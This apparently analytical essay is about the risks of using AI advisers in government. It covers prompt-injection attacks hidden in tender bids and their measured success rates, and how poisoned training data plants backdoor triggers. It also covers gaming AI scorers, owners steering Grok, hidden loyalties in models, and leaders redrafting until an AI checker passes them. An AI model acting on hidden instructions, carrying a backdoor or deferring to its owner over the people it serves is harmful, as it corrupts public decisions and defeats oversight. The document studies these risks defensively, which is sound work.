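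Newer models are harder to mislead, but the figures depend heavily on the task and the number of attempts. The Claude figures below come from VentureBeat, and the GPT figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Model and test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding in a restricted environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
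| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 1,810 attacks from earlier competitions | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 1,810 attacks from earlier competitions | 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own automated attacks | 1 | 0.21% |

A firm submits only one bid, but if the ministry uses a commercial model, the firm can practise on the same model beforehand, so the success rate for a single attempt may understate its chances. Its practice will be imperfect, because it doesn't know the ministry's system prompt. Participants in the competition could see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the competition's success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. But the 1,810 attacks were not new when they were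 tried on OpenAI's models, and a new attack designed for a particular model may succeed more often.

None of these tests involved ranking bids, and the closest evidence is about grading. gentic.news' *Frontier AI Models Resist Prompt Injection Attacks in Grading, New Study Finds* reports that hidden instructions in submitted texts did not significantly bias the leading models' marks, while smaller and older models were more vulnerable. A ministry that picks a small model to save money may lose some of this protection.

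Officials can limit the damage from hidden instructions by using the model only to extract facts and ranking the bids with a fixed formula, which also helps with consistency. If the model reads each bid separately, a hidden instruction can falsify only the facts about the firm that wrote it, and an official can check those against public records. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends requiring human approval before AI agents make payments or export data.

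### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also try to influence the model before the ministry buys it. The attacker publishes documents that link a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, to a certain behaviour, and hopes that a developer will train on them. If this works, the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Researchers call this a backdoor. A firm that had planted one could activate it by using the phrase in its bid.

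In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor in every size of model they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). A hundred documents were not enough. The largest models saw over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of their training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be impractical for large models.

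The backdoor in that experiment only made the models produce gibberish, which is very different from subtly favoring one construction firm. Today's leading models are also probably much larger than those tested. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

Planted text does reach the collections that developers use. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, held about 40,000 English-language pages from the Pravda network by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab expects this to skew future models' answers. But the pages tell many different stories, so they are not comparable to 250 documents that all teach the same response to the same trigger, and developers filter what they take from the archive. The low rates that Greene and Shapiro found suggest that any effect on the leading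 models has been small so far.

A ministry that fine-tunes a model on its own past tenders may be easier to attack, because firms wrote much of that text. Checking each firm's text separately might not reveal an attack. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes training data that changed a model's behaviour only when mixed with other data. The researchers told a small model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the copy answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

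Their explanation is that the model needs examples both with and without the name. If every training example mentions Michael, the model could link the German habit to the task of listing numbers instead of to the name. The ordinary lists involve the same task without the name, so training links the habit to the name. In another experiment, the same kind of mixing raised the share of harmful answers from 6.7% to 15.7%.

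The poisoned lists made up almost 5% of the mixture, more than a single bidder would normally contribute to a ministry's records, and Clarke and colleagues tested only small models. Still, a ministry should test the finished model as well as its training data. Even then, it will miss a backdoor if the tests don't include the trigger.

### Writing what the model rewards

Bidders can exploit an AI adviser without cheating. Suppose the adviser scores bids for a road contract out of 100. Price is worth up to 40 points, calculated as 40 × (lowest price ÷ the bid's price), so the cheapest bid gets all 40. The written plan is worth up to 60 points, five for each of twelve topics, such as drainage or noise, that the model judges the plan to cover well. One firm bids €200 million, the same as its cheapest rival, and covers seven topics well. To raise its score, it can improve the road it proposes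 to build, or it can pay a consultant who knows how the model scores plans to add a few convincing paragraphs.

| Version of the bid | Extra cost | Plan | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 35 | 40.0 | 75.0 |
| Better drainage, one more topic covered | €4 million | 40 | 39.2 | 79.2 |
| Better wording, four more topics covered | €20,000 | 55 | 40.0 | 95.0 |

Paying the consultant to improve the plan's wording earns the firm almost a thousand times as many points per euro as improving the drainage. The firm would beat a rival with a better road and 85 points by improving its wording, but would lose to that rival if it improved its drainage instead. Once every firm hires the same consultant, all the plans score close to 60 and the contract goes to the cheapest bid, so the ministry learns nothing from the plans.

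AI developers have the same problem when they grade their own models. OpenAI tests models on medical questions and gives each answer points for the items it covers on a list. Longer answers can earn more points without being more useful, so in the clinicians' version of the test, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. This reduced GPT-5.5's score from 57.2 to 51.8. A ministry could make a similar deduction, but consultants would soon learn to write shorter paragraphs that cover just as many topics.

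Human evaluators also reward good writing, and firms hired professional bid writers long before language models existed. But a firm can run a hundred drafts through a commercial model before the deadline, which it can't do with the ministry's human evaluators. Keeping the choice of model secret would make this harder, but it would also make it harder for losing bidders to challenge their scores. A better solution is to give fewer points for promises and more for facts that the firm can't rewrite, such as how late it finished its last five roads.

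### Are people harder to mislead?

Politicians and officials are also targets. Lobbyists press them with selective facts, fraudsters send them false reports, and blackmailers threaten to reveal their secrets. The entries for people below are rough judgements, because nobody can run thousands of experiments in which people are blackmailed to measure how often it works.

| Method | Cost per attempt | Chance of detection | Reach of one success | Does the target learn? |
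|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying a minister | High, mostly staff time | High where lobbyists must register | One law or policy | Slowly, and a successor starts again |
| Deceiving a minister | Moderate | Moderate if aides check the sources | Usually one decision | Yes, once someone exposes the lie |
| Blackmailing a minister | High, with a risk of prison | Low while the victim stays silent | Every decision until the victim leaves office | The victim knows but may be afraid to act |
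| Hiding instructions in a bid | Very low | Low in the answer, higher in the file | Potentially every office with the same model | Yes, if the developer retrains it |

The biggest difference between misleading an AI adviser and blackmailing a minister is cost. The competition's $40,000 prize pool came to about 15 cents per attempt and $4.60 per successful attack, not counting the participants' unpaid time. A blackmailer first has to find a damaging secret and can't try a thousand versions of a threat on the same minister. A blackmail victim also knows about the threat and can go to the police, while a ministry may never notice that a bid has misled its adviser.

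The same deception can mislead both people and AI systems. *OpenAI выявила российскую ботоферму, использовавшую ChatGPT*, a 2026 news report, describes accounts that used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a website posing as an Israeli think tank. A minister's aide could mistake the institute's publications for real research as easily as a chatbot could. OpenAI found and blocked the accounts.

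Although AI advisers are easy to attack, they may become safer from outside influence than human advisers over time, because a ministry can keep a copy of everything they read. An auditor who finds a hidden instruction in one bid can search earlier bids for similar wording, delete it and rerun the affected tenders. The bid also has the firm's name on it, which makes it better evidence than a threat spoken in private.

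Developers can learn from far more attacks on their models than any government could from attempts to mislead its ministers. Dziemian and colleagues passed the successful attacks to the companies whose models had failed. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained to find a model's weaknesses before release. OpenAI used this approach to train GPT-6 Astra. The fall from 27.0% to 8.5% between two of OpenAI's models suggests that such training works.

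But developers can only fix attacks that somebody has recognised. A planted article looks like any other source in the log, and a bid that suits the model's criteria breaks no rules. The ministry can't retrain a commercial model itself, so it may have to wait months for a fix, while every other office using that model has the same weakness. In the meantime, it can test its adviser with its own fake articles and doctored bids before each large tender, and have people rank the real bids if the adviser fails.

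## How the company or government that runs the AI could steer it

The company or government that runs an AI adviser can change it directly, while an outsider has to trick it. The operator can also add a bias on purpose and then hide it, on top of the biases that models pick up without anyone intending it.

### Where an owner can intervene

Suppose a prime minister wants the ministry's AI adviser to favour construction firms that finance the governing party. The prime minister could intervene in at least five places.

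| What the owner changes | How it could help the party's firms | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Leave out news reports about their failed projects | The developer's data staff, or outsiders if the developer publishes the data |
| Ratings | Tell raters to prefer answers that play down late completion | The raters, and anyone who compares the new model with the old one |
| System prompt | Add a line that favours "experience with government projects" | Staff who can open the prompt, or everyone if the operator publishes it |
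| Model version | Give the ministry a different version from the one auditors tested | Technicians, and auditors who can check which version is running |
| Logs | Delete the conversations that would reveal the other changes | Whoever runs the servers or keeps a second copy |

One person can change the system prompt, whereas changing the training data or the ratings takes weeks or months and involves many people, any of whom might disclose the change. The logs of a minister's questions are also valuable, because anyone who can read them learns what the government is planning.

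### What happened to Grok in 2025

The best-documented case of an owner changing a chatbot's politics is Grok, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI and answers questions publicly on his social network, X. In February 2025, users found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and said an employee had added it without approval.

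On 14 May Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Musk often posts about the subject. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. It promised to publish Grok's prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

In early July xAI itself added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Adolf Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the instruction and apologised, but put most of the blame on a separate code update, which for 16 hours had made Grok echo users' posts, including extremist ones. Two Democratic members of Congress later quoted Grok's explanation that "Elon's recent tweaks" had weakened its "woke filters". The timing of the changes is better evidence than that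 explanation, which is weak because a language model has no record of what its developer changed.

Grok 4 came out the same week, and users saw it search for Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and looked up what its company or Musk might think. If xAI is right, a model can defer to its owner without anyone telling it to.

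Musk also changed Grok's answers deliberately. After Grok named misinformation and polarisation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, he called the answer idiotic and promised a fix. The next day's version named low birth rates instead. The *New York Times* asked successive versions of Grok 41 political questions and found that by 11 July more than half of the answers had moved right. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues, so the steering worked but was imprecise.

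Outsiders also can't always tell who steered an AI. In November 2025 Grok began rating Musk as better looking than Brad Pitt and as the world's top human, ahead of Leonardo da Vinci, according to The Daily Beast's *Musk Makes His Hitler-Loving Chatbot Praise Him as a Handsome Genius*. Musk said users had manipulated it with their prompts, but nobody outside xAI could check whether that was the whole explanation.

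People noticed these problems quickly because Grok was answering in front of millions of people. An AI advising a minister would answer in private, so a similar change could go unnoticed for months.

The US government bought Grok anyway. Days after the Hitler posts, xAI announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. A senator called the contract "dangerous" in a speech printed in the Congressional Record as *Department of Defense and Grok AI* (2025). xAI also opened sales to every federal agency in the same announcement, according to The New Republic. The price that September was 42 cents, Roytburg reported in *Elon Musk just sold Grok to U.S. government for 42 cents* (2025).

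### Trump's questions about Venezuela

Cortellessa's *What Trump Has Built* (2026), a *TIME* profile published in October, reports that Trump spent hours questioning Grok in the Oval Office in December 2025, at a meeting with Musk. He asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok reportedly described Maduro as a deeply unpopular dictator whose downfall many would celebrate. US forces seized Maduro the following month. People did celebrate in the streets, and officials said Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious". The account of the conversation comes from one unnamed official who was there. Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) points out that *TIME*'s report included no response from the White House, Musk or xAI.

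The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) reports that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats when he consulted it. There is also no sign that xAI shaped the answer, and another company's model might well have given a similar one. But Trump asked only about the public mood, which is a small part of deciding whether to attack a country.

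Who owns the adviser also matters. A US official with Musk's business interests would risk prosecution for taking part in decisions that affect them, but no such rule applies to a chatbot he owns. The rules also don't cover the rich friends who have always advised presidents informally. The question itself was sensitive too, because it would have given anyone at xAI who could read the log a hint of a secret military operation weeks in advance.

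On 28 October, six days before the midterm elections, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Oversight committees, wrote to Trump about the report. Their letter (House Judiciary Democrats, 2026) is openly hostile and refers to a "Hitler-friendly chatbot", but its legal argument is more sober. Under the Presidential Records Act, documents that a president or his staff create or receive in their official work belong to the United States. Raskin and Garcia argue that this includes questions to chatbots and the answers. They asked Trump to preserve both, for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity as well as Grok. They also requested a private briefing by 11 November on how the White House used AI and whether outside companies could access the conversations.

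A White House official told Politico that the administration preserves all records required by law, but what the law requires is in dispute. The administration claims that the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional and has appealed a court order blocking it from evading the act, according to *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court* (2026) by American Oversight, a party to the case. The appeal judges sharply questioned Trump's argument that he owns the records, Hallas reported in *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records* (2026).

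The Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. On 18 November the White House counsel, William Scharf, told them that officials did not have to comply with their letters before January, and that the letters were meant to "harass and aggrandize". Gooding's *White House Rebuffs Robert Garcia, Democrats’ Demands for Trump Circle Oversight* describes this as a response to the Democrats' demands in general and does not mention the one about AI.

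Two days later Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House of any request from Congress about their work for the executive branch. They must also withhold communications that the White House or an agency considers privileged, and may lose their contracts if they refuse, according to *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* (Higham, 2026). xAI is a federal contractor, so the order could well apply if Congress asked it for the president's chat logs. The White House could then decide whether Congress sees records of the White House's own conduct.

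### Corrupt AI

Transparency International uses the term "corrupt AI" for the abuse of AI systems by people who hold public power for private gain. A politician might commission a system for a corrupt purpose, such as making fake videos of an opponent. An official might tamper with a legitimate system, for example by changing a fraud detector's code so that it skips a friend's company. Someone might also misuse a system that works as designed. For example, whoever controls an anti-corruption system such as China's Zero Trust can use it to collect material on rivals.

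Transparency International expects this kind of corruption to be tempting because it is easy to deny. An official who rigs a tender by adjusting a model can blame the algorithm for a choice they would otherwise have to explain. Staff who work alongside automated systems may also get less training and gradually lose the skill to recognise a rigged case.

Musk held no government post in December 2025, so if xAI had slanted Grok's advice to suit his businesses, that would not have been corrupt AI under this definition. The definition also doesn't cover a ruler who steers a model out of conviction, without private gain. A law against corrupt AI would therefore need separate rules for private owners and for political steering.

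### Staff who can refuse

Rulers who want something illegal done usually need many people to do it, and those people can refuse. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament building. Officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check by letting a small group replace the soldiers and officials it depends on with systems that obey it. They also warn of secret loyalties, where someone trains a model to serve them while it appears neutral to everyone else.

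The check that human staff provide matters in ordinary administration too. Suppose rigging a tender takes three people, each as likely to comply as the people in the cheating experiment by Köbis and colleagues (42%). If they decide independently, all three will comply only 7% of the time. Three copies of GPT-4 would probably all make the same choice, so the chance would stay close to the 93% compliance rate of a single copy. But human staff don't always provide much of a check. A minister can pick three loyal subordinates, and Albanian prosecutors allege that officials at the agency behind Diella worked together to rig tenders.

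One reply is that developers can build AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude (2026) compares the model to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. A model that refuses reliably could be a stronger check than human staff, because a ruler can't search through its copies for a more willing one.

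But the ruler can buy a different model. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told employees of another Musk company, SpaceX, that his department would not use AI models "that won’t allow you to fight wars", according to Gizmodo. Fighting wars is lawful work for a defence department, and no elected government wants a supplier to veto its policies. But a government could also use its purchasing power to replace a model that refused to do something illegal.

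Somebody also has to list which orders count as unlawful. A government that writes the list can also shorten it, while letting the company write it allows unelected people to overrule elected officials. A parliament or court has a better claim to write the list, but it would still have to verify that the model follows it. Tests can miss a hidden loyalty that appears only after a certain phrase, and the owner can retrain the model after it passes. Lawyers also disagree about whether many of the most important orders are lawful. For example, Raskin and Garcia say that the attack on Venezuela bypassed Congress's power to declare war. An AI asked to help plan the attack would have had to treat it as either lawful or unlawful.

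### How rules for AI can help the next government

*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) presents a mathematical model of unclear cases like these. It examines what happens when one government sets up AI in good faith and another inherits it.

The model has three stages. First, the state sets safeguards that are slow to change, such as the right to appeal. Then its institutions, under pressure to save money, decide how much of the administration AI should handle (the scale, x) and how standardised to make the rules for checking its decisions (the codification, s, from 0 to 1). Finally, a new leader takes over, who may be a democrat or an autocrat. The checking system either passes a proposed action or flags it. Scale and codification tend to rise together. Human reviewers can handle only a limited number of borderline cases, so a system that covers more cases needs more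 standardised rules.

An autocrat can break the rules openly, but codifying the rules makes this harder because violations show up in the records. A quieter method is to keep revising a legally doubtful action until the checking system approves it. Suppose a new minister wants a party donor to win the contract for the forty-kilometre road. The minister drafts tender criteria that only the donor can meet. The system flags them, but approves a version after twenty rewrites. Human procurement officials would probably have noticed the pattern by the third draft, and one of them might have called a journalist.

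Let ρ be the chance that a draft both passes and does serious damage, and ψ the chance that it then survives legal challenges long enough to matter. With M drafts at each of N decision points,

chance that at least one attempt succeeds = 1 − (1 − ρψ)^(M × N)

If ρ is 2%, ψ is 50%, and the leader can try 20 drafts at each of 10 decision points, the chance is 87%. Limiting the leader to three drafts per decision point reduces the chance to 26%.

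For the main results, Peterson uses a simpler measure of exposure to quiet abuse, μ = μ₀ + ηxs. Here μ₀ is the exposure that exists without standardised AI review, and η is how much scale and codification together add to it. If F₀ is the chance that open abuse succeeds, then under an autocrat

chance that democratic checks fail = 1 − (1 − F₀) × e^(−μ)

The table shows what this means with invented numbers, where μ₀ is 0 and ηx is 0.4.

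| Codification (s) | Open abuse succeeds | Quiet abuse succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 18% | 30% |
| 1 | 5% | 33% | 36% |

The first round of rules makes the country safer by preventing a lot of open abuse. The second round prevents only a little more, but makes the checking system so predictable that a dishonest leader can learn to get around it. In general, more codification becomes harmful once (1 − F₀) × ηx is larger than the rate at which it still reduces F₀. Peterson also finds that the danger can outlast its cause. For example, if a government expands AI during a budget crisis, later democratic governments may undo only part of the expansion.

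These results depend on the model's assumptions, especially that each new round of rules deters open abuse less than the last and that predictable rules help insiders. Both assumptions are plausible, but the model contains no data, so a ministry can't use it to work out whether it has too few rules or too many. Peterson acknowledges that officials can learn to get around paper procedures too.

In Peterson's model, codification has two effects. It makes decisions easier for overseers to audit, which always reduces the risk, but it also gives insiders a stable test that they can retake until they pass, which causes the harm. A ministry can therefore still keep records, while limiting the number of drafts, keeping the people who write tenders away from the checking system, and making appeals fast.

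### Safeguards against owners

Publishing the system prompt is the easiest safeguard, but Grok's case shows its limits. xAI had been publishing Grok's prompts since May 2025, so in July outsiders could quickly find the line about politically incorrect claims. Publication didn't prevent the damage, and it revealed nothing about the code update that xAI mainly blamed. It also doesn't prove that the published prompt is the one in use, which an auditor would need access to the running system to confirm.

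Investigators can use saved records to see what a leader asked and what the AI answered. The records are useful only if someone other than the leader or the owner holds a copy, as the dispute over Trump's conversations shows. A national archive or an audit court could automatically receive each conversation, along with the model version and system prompt in use. The archive should also keep the drafts that a checking system rejected. Twenty rejected versions of one tender are strong evidence of what the minister was trying to do, even though the version that passed may look harmless. In this respect, an AI adviser could make leaders easier to hold to account than they are now.

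Transparency International recommends letting academics and civil society, as well as state authorities, audit the code and data, with personal details masked. Auditors could ask the ministry's system the same few hundred questions every week and look for sudden shifts, much as the *New York Times* did with Grok. This would catch a crude change to the system prompt, but probably not a secret loyalty. Auditors also need protection from the government they audit, since a prime minister who can dismiss them could do so before tampering with the system.

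The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so outsiders can run their own copy and compare its answers with those from a ministry's copy. The Swiss public institutions that released the open model Apertus in 2025 also documented its training data. But a ministry can still add a secret system prompt to an open model or fine-tune its own copy.

Public ownership would keep someone like Musk from controlling a government's AI adviser, but it would give that control to the government. A publicly owned model is safer if no single office controls all of it. For example, a parliamentary body could approve changes to the system prompt, an audit court could hold the logs, and the ministry could use the system but not alter it. A prime minister who wanted to favour firms linked to their party would then need help from people in three institutions, any of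 whom could refuse.

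## What is lost when people's lives become administrative data

An AI system can treat someone badly even if nobody steers or deceives it, because it may lack the one fact that should have settled the case. Paper forms also reduce people to data, and a welfare office with a million claimants could hardly work without them, so critics' frequent complaint that AI does this is too broad. A more precise complaint is that a fact that should change the decision is lost before the decision is made, and nobody restores it.

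### From a life to a decision

Suppose Anna earns A$2,000 a fortnight in an Australian warehouse from July until the job ends at Christmas. From January to June she looks after her father, who has had a stroke, while applying for part-time work, and she claims unemployment benefit for those 13 fortnights. Australia bases each payment on the claimant's income in that fortnight, and Anna truthfully reports that she has earned nothing.

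| Step | What the government has | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Her income in each fortnight of her claim: A$0 | Her father's stroke |
| Record | Her employer's figure for the tax year: A$26,000 | The dates when she earned it |
| Score | A mismatch of A$26,000 between her tax and benefit records | The innocent explanation for the mismatch |
| Decision | A debt and a letter demanding payment | Whether the letter reached her and whether she can pay |

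Caring for her father doesn't affect Anna's debt, though it might entitle her to a carer's payment she has never heard of. The decision is wrong because of the missing dates.

### How Robodebt created false debts

Australia made hundreds of thousands of decisions in roughly this way between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme that its critics named Robodebt. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, investigated it. According to the commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), software compared employers' figures from the tax office with what claimants had declared. If a claimant did not explain a mismatch, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole tax year. For Anna, that gives

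A$26,000 ÷ 26 fortnights = A$1,000 per fortnight

The software therefore counts A$1,000 of income in each of the 13 fortnights when Anna earned nothing. If the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 60 cents for every dollar of income above A$150, an income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$510. Over 13 fortnights, Anna would appear to have received A$6,630 too much, although she owes nothing. Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring the total to A$7,293.

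Logging on to check the figures could make things worse. Many people confirmed the annual total because it was correct, but nobody had warned them that the software would then average it.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but few claimants do. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed government data for the commission, reports on Austaxpolicy that fewer than 3% of people with earnings on youth payments had a stable income over the year, compared with about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit. Deanna Amato, whose court case forced the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful, had worked for half the year and studied for the other half. *Debt by design* (Whiteford, 2021) reports that her debt fell from just over A$3,200 to A$1.48 once the agency collected information from her employers.

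The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, already had claimants' fortnightly income reports, which were better than the annual total. Before Robodebt, a mismatch only prompted an officer to look into the case. Officers checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the claimants and asked employers for details if necessary. Robodebt started with 866,857 possible overpayments and treated the employer's figure as correct unless the claimant could disprove it. Some of the debts went back five years, although the department's website had told people to keep their payslips for only six months.

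By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging. The government had hoped to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Instead, it refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. The commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department claimed they owed money. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

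Robodebt used a simple rule and did not learn from data, so its errors did not come from an opaque model. A far more capable AI system would have had the same problem if it had been told to decide from the annual income total alone.

People also kept the scheme going after they had reason to know it was wrong. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, yet the cabinet proposal did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled another department while the cabinet proposal was being prepared, and the other had misled the ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government. The commission did not refer either official to prosecutors because it lacked enough evidence admissible in a criminal court.

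### Why governments lose information

Governments have always had to simplify people's lives to govern them, as the political scientist James C. Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Early states knew little about who their subjects were, what they owned or where they lived. Officials gradually introduced permanent surnames, land registers and standard weights, which made society "legible", meaning that a distant office could record everyone in the same way. Scott compares these simplifications to abridged maps. Leaving things out of a map does little harm until someone has the power to enforce it. The Australian government could take Anna's next tax refund whether or not any official believed she had earned A$1,000 in March. Still, it could not have paid her a benefit without legible records.

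The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), arguing against central economic planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, was more concerned with knowledge that never reaches the central office. Much of the knowledge needed for a good decision concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle this week. Hayek held that such knowledge "cannot enter into statistics", which lump together things that differ in important ways, so planners should leave these decisions to the "man on the spot". His solution was the price system. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise without knowing why. A welfare office has no prices from which to learn who needs help, so only his case for local decisions applies to it.

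Hayek's argument covers two different losses. Some facts are never recorded, such as how much care Anna's father needed. Others are recorded but lost when the records are summarized. The dates of Anna's job were on her payslips, but her employer reported only one total for the year. Better software can recover the dates, but not how much care her father needed.

Lipsky, in *Street-level Bureaucracy* (1980), studied Hayek's people on the spot, such as teachers, police officers and welfare staff. They are supposed to respond to each person individually, but they have too many cases and fall back on routines. They also make policy in practice, because they decide how a general rule applies to the person in front of them. An officer who saw that Anna's payslips stopped at Christmas could have closed her case in five minutes. A whistleblower alleged that Robodebt officers were not allowed to check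 the system's results against evidence people had already supplied, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. But Lipsky also observed that when officers are overworked, their routines can turn into stereotypes.

A measure can also lose its meaning because managers start using it as a target. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, originally stated that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that even a real pattern can depend on how institutions worked when the data was collected.

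For example, before Robodebt, officers examined each file, so the number of completed reviews was a reasonable sign of how much overpayment they had found. Robodebt's managers measured success by the number of reviews and the savings. Whiteford notes that the number of interventions rose from 20,000 in 2015–16 to nearly 800,000 the following year. Most of these no longer involved an officer examining the file, so the number was no longer a reasonable sign of overpayment. Senior managers nevertheless told the minister that the scheme was a resounding success.

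### What a language model can recover

Language models can interpret an ordinary letter, which computers could barely do when Scott, Hayek and Lipsky were writing. Anna could write that the warehouse let her go at Christmas and that she has been caring for her father since. The model could identify this as the reason for the mismatch, request her last payslip and point her to the carer's payment. It could do this at any hour, in Vietnamese if she prefers, and in all 866,857 cases. Robodebt's designers removed officers from the process largely to save money, which is much harder to justify when a model can read the files cheaply.

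Governments have started to use AI to sort what people write to them. According to press reports from January 2025, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions receives about 25,000 letters a day and has used an AI system to pick out those from people who may be vulnerable. The same year, the UK government announced the first live use of Consult, an AI tool that sorts replies to public consultations. It sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, and the government said the results were nearly identical to those of officials.

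Faster reading and agreement with officials are useful, but neither shows that the important details are kept. Consult assigns each response to a theme, much as a form would. If one person in 2,000 describes a danger nobody else has noticed, that response may end up under "safety" with 300 others. An official who sorts by theme can lose it too. A welfare agency could test for this by putting a decisive fact, such as the date a job ended, in invented letters and checking whether it reaches the final decision.

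Free text also contains information that a form rightly leaves out. Anna's spelling and dialect are irrelevant to her entitlement, but Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues found that dialect affected models' assessments of people. An entry of "A$0" on a form doesn't reveal her dialect, so it can't affect the assessment. As with the road bids, it is safer to have the model extract only the relevant facts. In this case, Anna could also correct them before the agency calculates her benefit.

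### What remains missing

Even an AI system that understood every letter it received would miss people who never write. In the 2015 trials of Robodebt, only about 40% of the people contacted responded. The department wrote to former claimants at the addresses on file, which could be years out of date, and if they didn't reply, the software averaged their income. People who have never applied for anything are even harder to find. A man who sleeps in his car and is afraid of officials may not appear in any welfare file, though an outreach worker could find him by walking round the car park.

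Other needs go unrecorded because people don't mention them. Some claimants were reluctant to ask old employers for payslips because doing so would reveal that they were on benefits. Anna might not mention her father in a letter about a debt because she has no reason to think he is relevant. A chatbot could ask whether she cares for anyone, but only if its designers included the question or the model generated it, and she would have to trust the agency enough to answer.

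Goodhart's law applies to letters as well. Suppose a model moves every letter that mentions eviction to the top of the pile. Advice charities will soon notice and tell their clients to mention eviction whenever they honestly can. The word then becomes a weaker sign of urgency, and people without an adviser wait longer. If the agency also searches the letters for signs of fraud, claimants may write as little as possible. A more accurate model doesn't solve this, because people have more reason to write strategically when their letters have more influence.

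### Officials govern by numbers too

Defenders of AI rightly reply that human governments also treat people as statistics. A minister who sets a benefit rate for a million people has to rely on averages. The Australian case also supports them. Staff ran a manual version of Robodebt in 2015, before the online system existed, and they too relied on the annual figure when claimants did not respond. According to Self Employed Australia, the pilot's results implied that 60% of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate. The mistake was in the rule, and automation made it much faster and cheaper to repeat.

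Officials who are given more freedom can also misuse it. An officer who closes Anna's case out of sympathy can keep another case open because of the claimant's surname, and may not record why. In the Dutch childcare benefits case, staff singled out Ghanaians without the help of a model. A fixed rule offers some protection against such officials, provided that people can see and challenge it.

Robodebt had a fixed rule but lacked both protections. The debt notices did not explain the calculation. Some claimants appealed anyway, and tribunal members cancelled debts because averaging alone could not prove them. But the tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, so the department could correct those cases and keep averaging everyone else's income.

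The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended safeguards for automated decisions rather than an end to them. It said people should have a clear route to review and a plain explanation of how each automated process works, and independent experts should have access to the rules and algorithms. It also wanted vulnerable people to get more face-to-face support and senior managers to spend some time serving the public themselves.

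An agency could go further and let its software close a case by itself only in the claimant's favour. A named official would need evidence about the particular fortnights before demanding any money back. Some real overpayments would go uncollected. Nobody knows how many of the debts recovered under Robodebt were too small to cover the cost of collecting them, so it is hard to say how much that would matter.

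## Whether an AI can tell what people need and want

An AI system could have every fact about Anna, including her father's stroke and the dates of her job, and still misjudge what she needs. Understanding a need can mean four things, and a system may be good at one and useless at another.

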